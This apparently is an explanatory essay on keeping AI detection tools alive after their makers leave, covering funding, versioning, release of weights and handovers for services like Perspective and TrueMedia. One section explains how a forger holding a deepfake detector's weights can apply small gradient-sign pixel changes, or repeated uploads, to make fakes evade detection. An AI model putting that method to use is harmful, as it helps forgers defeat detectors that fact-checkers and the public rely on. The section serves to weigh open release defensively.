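In 2022, Meta handed Dynabench to the nonprofit MLCommons. Dynabench is a website where people try to write questions that an AI model will get wrong, and researchers use the successful questions as harder tests. MLCommons also develops AI tests itself, and its group on AI risk includes companies, academics and civil-society organisations. Dynabench was presumably easier to take over than Perspective would have been, because it never had as much traffic.

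Hartmann and colleagues cite Dynabench as a precedent in their ten requirements for a successor to Perspective. Three of the requirements directly concern whether a tool keeps running and stays useful.

A tool should be open source and independent of any one company, including those whose products it measures. This lets other people repair the tool after its maker leaves, and it guards against a company weakening a test that its own product fails. ROOST will soon face this conflict of interest, because in November 2026 it launched a study of how accurately tools detect CSAM. Google makes one of these tools and helped fund ROOST. ROOST describes the study as independent, and readers can judge that better if it publishes its methods and any results that embarrass a funder.

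Every result should also list the version of the tool that produced it. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, does this in its widely used software for testing language models. When contributors change a test in a way that could alter scores, they raise its version number and record the date and reason. A researcher who finds an old score can then tell whether a new one is comparable. Perspective's users couldn't tell, and TrueMedia's code has no numbered releases to cite.

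Finally, several institutions should share the cost, so that no single departure ends the service. If Y is the yearly income, m the largest funder's share and F the fixed costs, the service can survive that funder's exit when:

(1 − m) × Y ≥ F

Suppose ten universities each pay £60,000 towards a classifier with fixed costs of £500,000. If one leaves, the remaining £540,000 still covers those costs, but if a second leaves, the service is £20,000 short and has to cut something. TrueMedia depended on one donor for almost all its funding, so m was close to 1 and the service could not have passed this test at any size.

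Hartmann and colleagues concede that "no durable model exists" for funding of this kind. They don't estimate what a successor would cost, so a university can't yet tell even roughly what its share would be. They propose that three academic societies, for computing, language technology and communication research, set up a permanent group with its own funding. The group could also take custody of tools that companies retire.

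Open code and data can remain available after a service shuts down, but they can still have its faults. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative to Perspective, was trained on data that Jigsaw released for public competitions. It covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's 18, and uses Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. Its makers warn that it scores swearing as toxic whatever the writer meant. Anyone who wants a different definition needs people to label new examples, which costs far more than copying the old ones.

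### Do open detectors help forgers?

A forger with a detector's weights can use them to find the smallest changes that make a fake pass. Let x be the fake picture, s(x) the detector's score, with higher scores meaning "more likely fake", and ε a change in brightness too small to notice. One standard method makes a new picture:

x′ = x − ε × sign(∇s(x))

The term ∇s(x) gives the effect of each pixel on the score. If brightening a pixel would raise the score, the method darkens it slightly, and vice versa. No single change is visible, but a picture has millions of pixels, and nearly all the changes lower the score. The forger can repeat this until the picture passes. The altered picture may also fool other detectors that learned to look for similar traces.

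Without the weights, the forger has to upload one version after another and watch the score. This also works but is slower, and the operator can limit uploads or notice thousands of nearly identical pictures. With the weights, the forger can test versions on a private computer, where the operator can't see them. This is the best argument for TrueMedia's decision to publish the code and hold back the weights.

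However, secrecy protects detectors less than this suggests. TrueMedia adapted several of its detectors from published research, so a forger could practise on the originals. Most forgers don't need to practise. Open detectors did little better than guessing on the fakes that Chandra and colleagues collected in 2024, and few of the people who made those fakes can have tested them against each detector. The forensics expert Hany Farid said in July 2026 that new deepfakes were evading tools he had created because the fakes had become so good, according to KASU's *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (2026).

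Platformer compares open safety tools with open security software such as OpenSSL, which encrypts web traffic. Attackers can read the code, but so can defenders, who find and repair flaws sooner. The comparison suits Osprey well because its code is public but each platform keeps its rules private. A spammer can learn how the engine works without learning what will trigger it.

The comparison fits deepfake detectors less well, because a detector that misses a new kind of fake needs new examples and more training, while a programmer can often fix a security flaw with a few lines of code. Open security software has also suffered from a lack of maintainers. In 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a serious flaw that had been in OpenSSL for about two years. Much of the web then relied on OpenSSL, but only a handful of people maintained it.

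An operator can keep its current weights private and release each set after replacing it. Researchers would get a fixed version to study, and forgers would get a detector the service no longer uses, though its replacement may share some of its weaknesses. When the service closes for good, it has no users left to protect, so the case for releasing the last weights becomes much stronger. The remaining danger is that forgers could use them to evade other detectors that learned the same traces.

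### What a good handover includes

The cheapest part of a handover is preserving what the owner already has. Hartmann and colleagues argue that Jigsaw could release its models and labelling instructions at very little cost if it did so while closing Perspective. The work becomes harder once the people who understand the files have left. An owner that wants the tool to keep running should pass on:

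- **The complete software.** This includes a list of every outside service it needs and what each one costs. TrueMedia's instructions name the services but not the yearly bill.
- **The weights, with dates and version numbers.** If open release is too risky, a lasting institution can hold them and decide who gets access.
- **The training examples and the instructions for labelling them.** Where the law or privacy rules out sharing the files, record numbers and scores are better than nothing.
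- **People who know the tool.** Georgetown got TrueMedia's former product manager.
- **Clear rights.** The new owner needs to know which licences, partner contracts and users' files it can lawfully take over.
- **Money for the first year or two.** Hartmann and colleagues suggest that Jigsaw could give a successor transitional funding.
- **A way to reach the old users.** TrueMedia's web address now leads to Georgetown's project, so people who remember the old service can find the new one.

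Where a tool or dataset ends up matters as much as what it contains. Before the European research project veraAI finished in 2025, its partners began moving its tools into places that fact-checkers already used, including a free browser extension, according to EBU's *And that's a wrap!* (2025). The tools therefore didn't need a new website or audience. The British charity Full Fact took over Fact-Check Insights, a large collection of published fact-checks, according to its *Archiving the content we check*. Full Fact already works with dozens of other fact-checkers and screens the researchers who ask for access.

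The old version of a service should stay online until the new one works, so that users can compare the two and move their records. If no one will take over a detector, its owner should switch off the public version and mark the code as unmaintained, as TrueMedia did, so that nobody mistakes a detector from 2024 for a current one.
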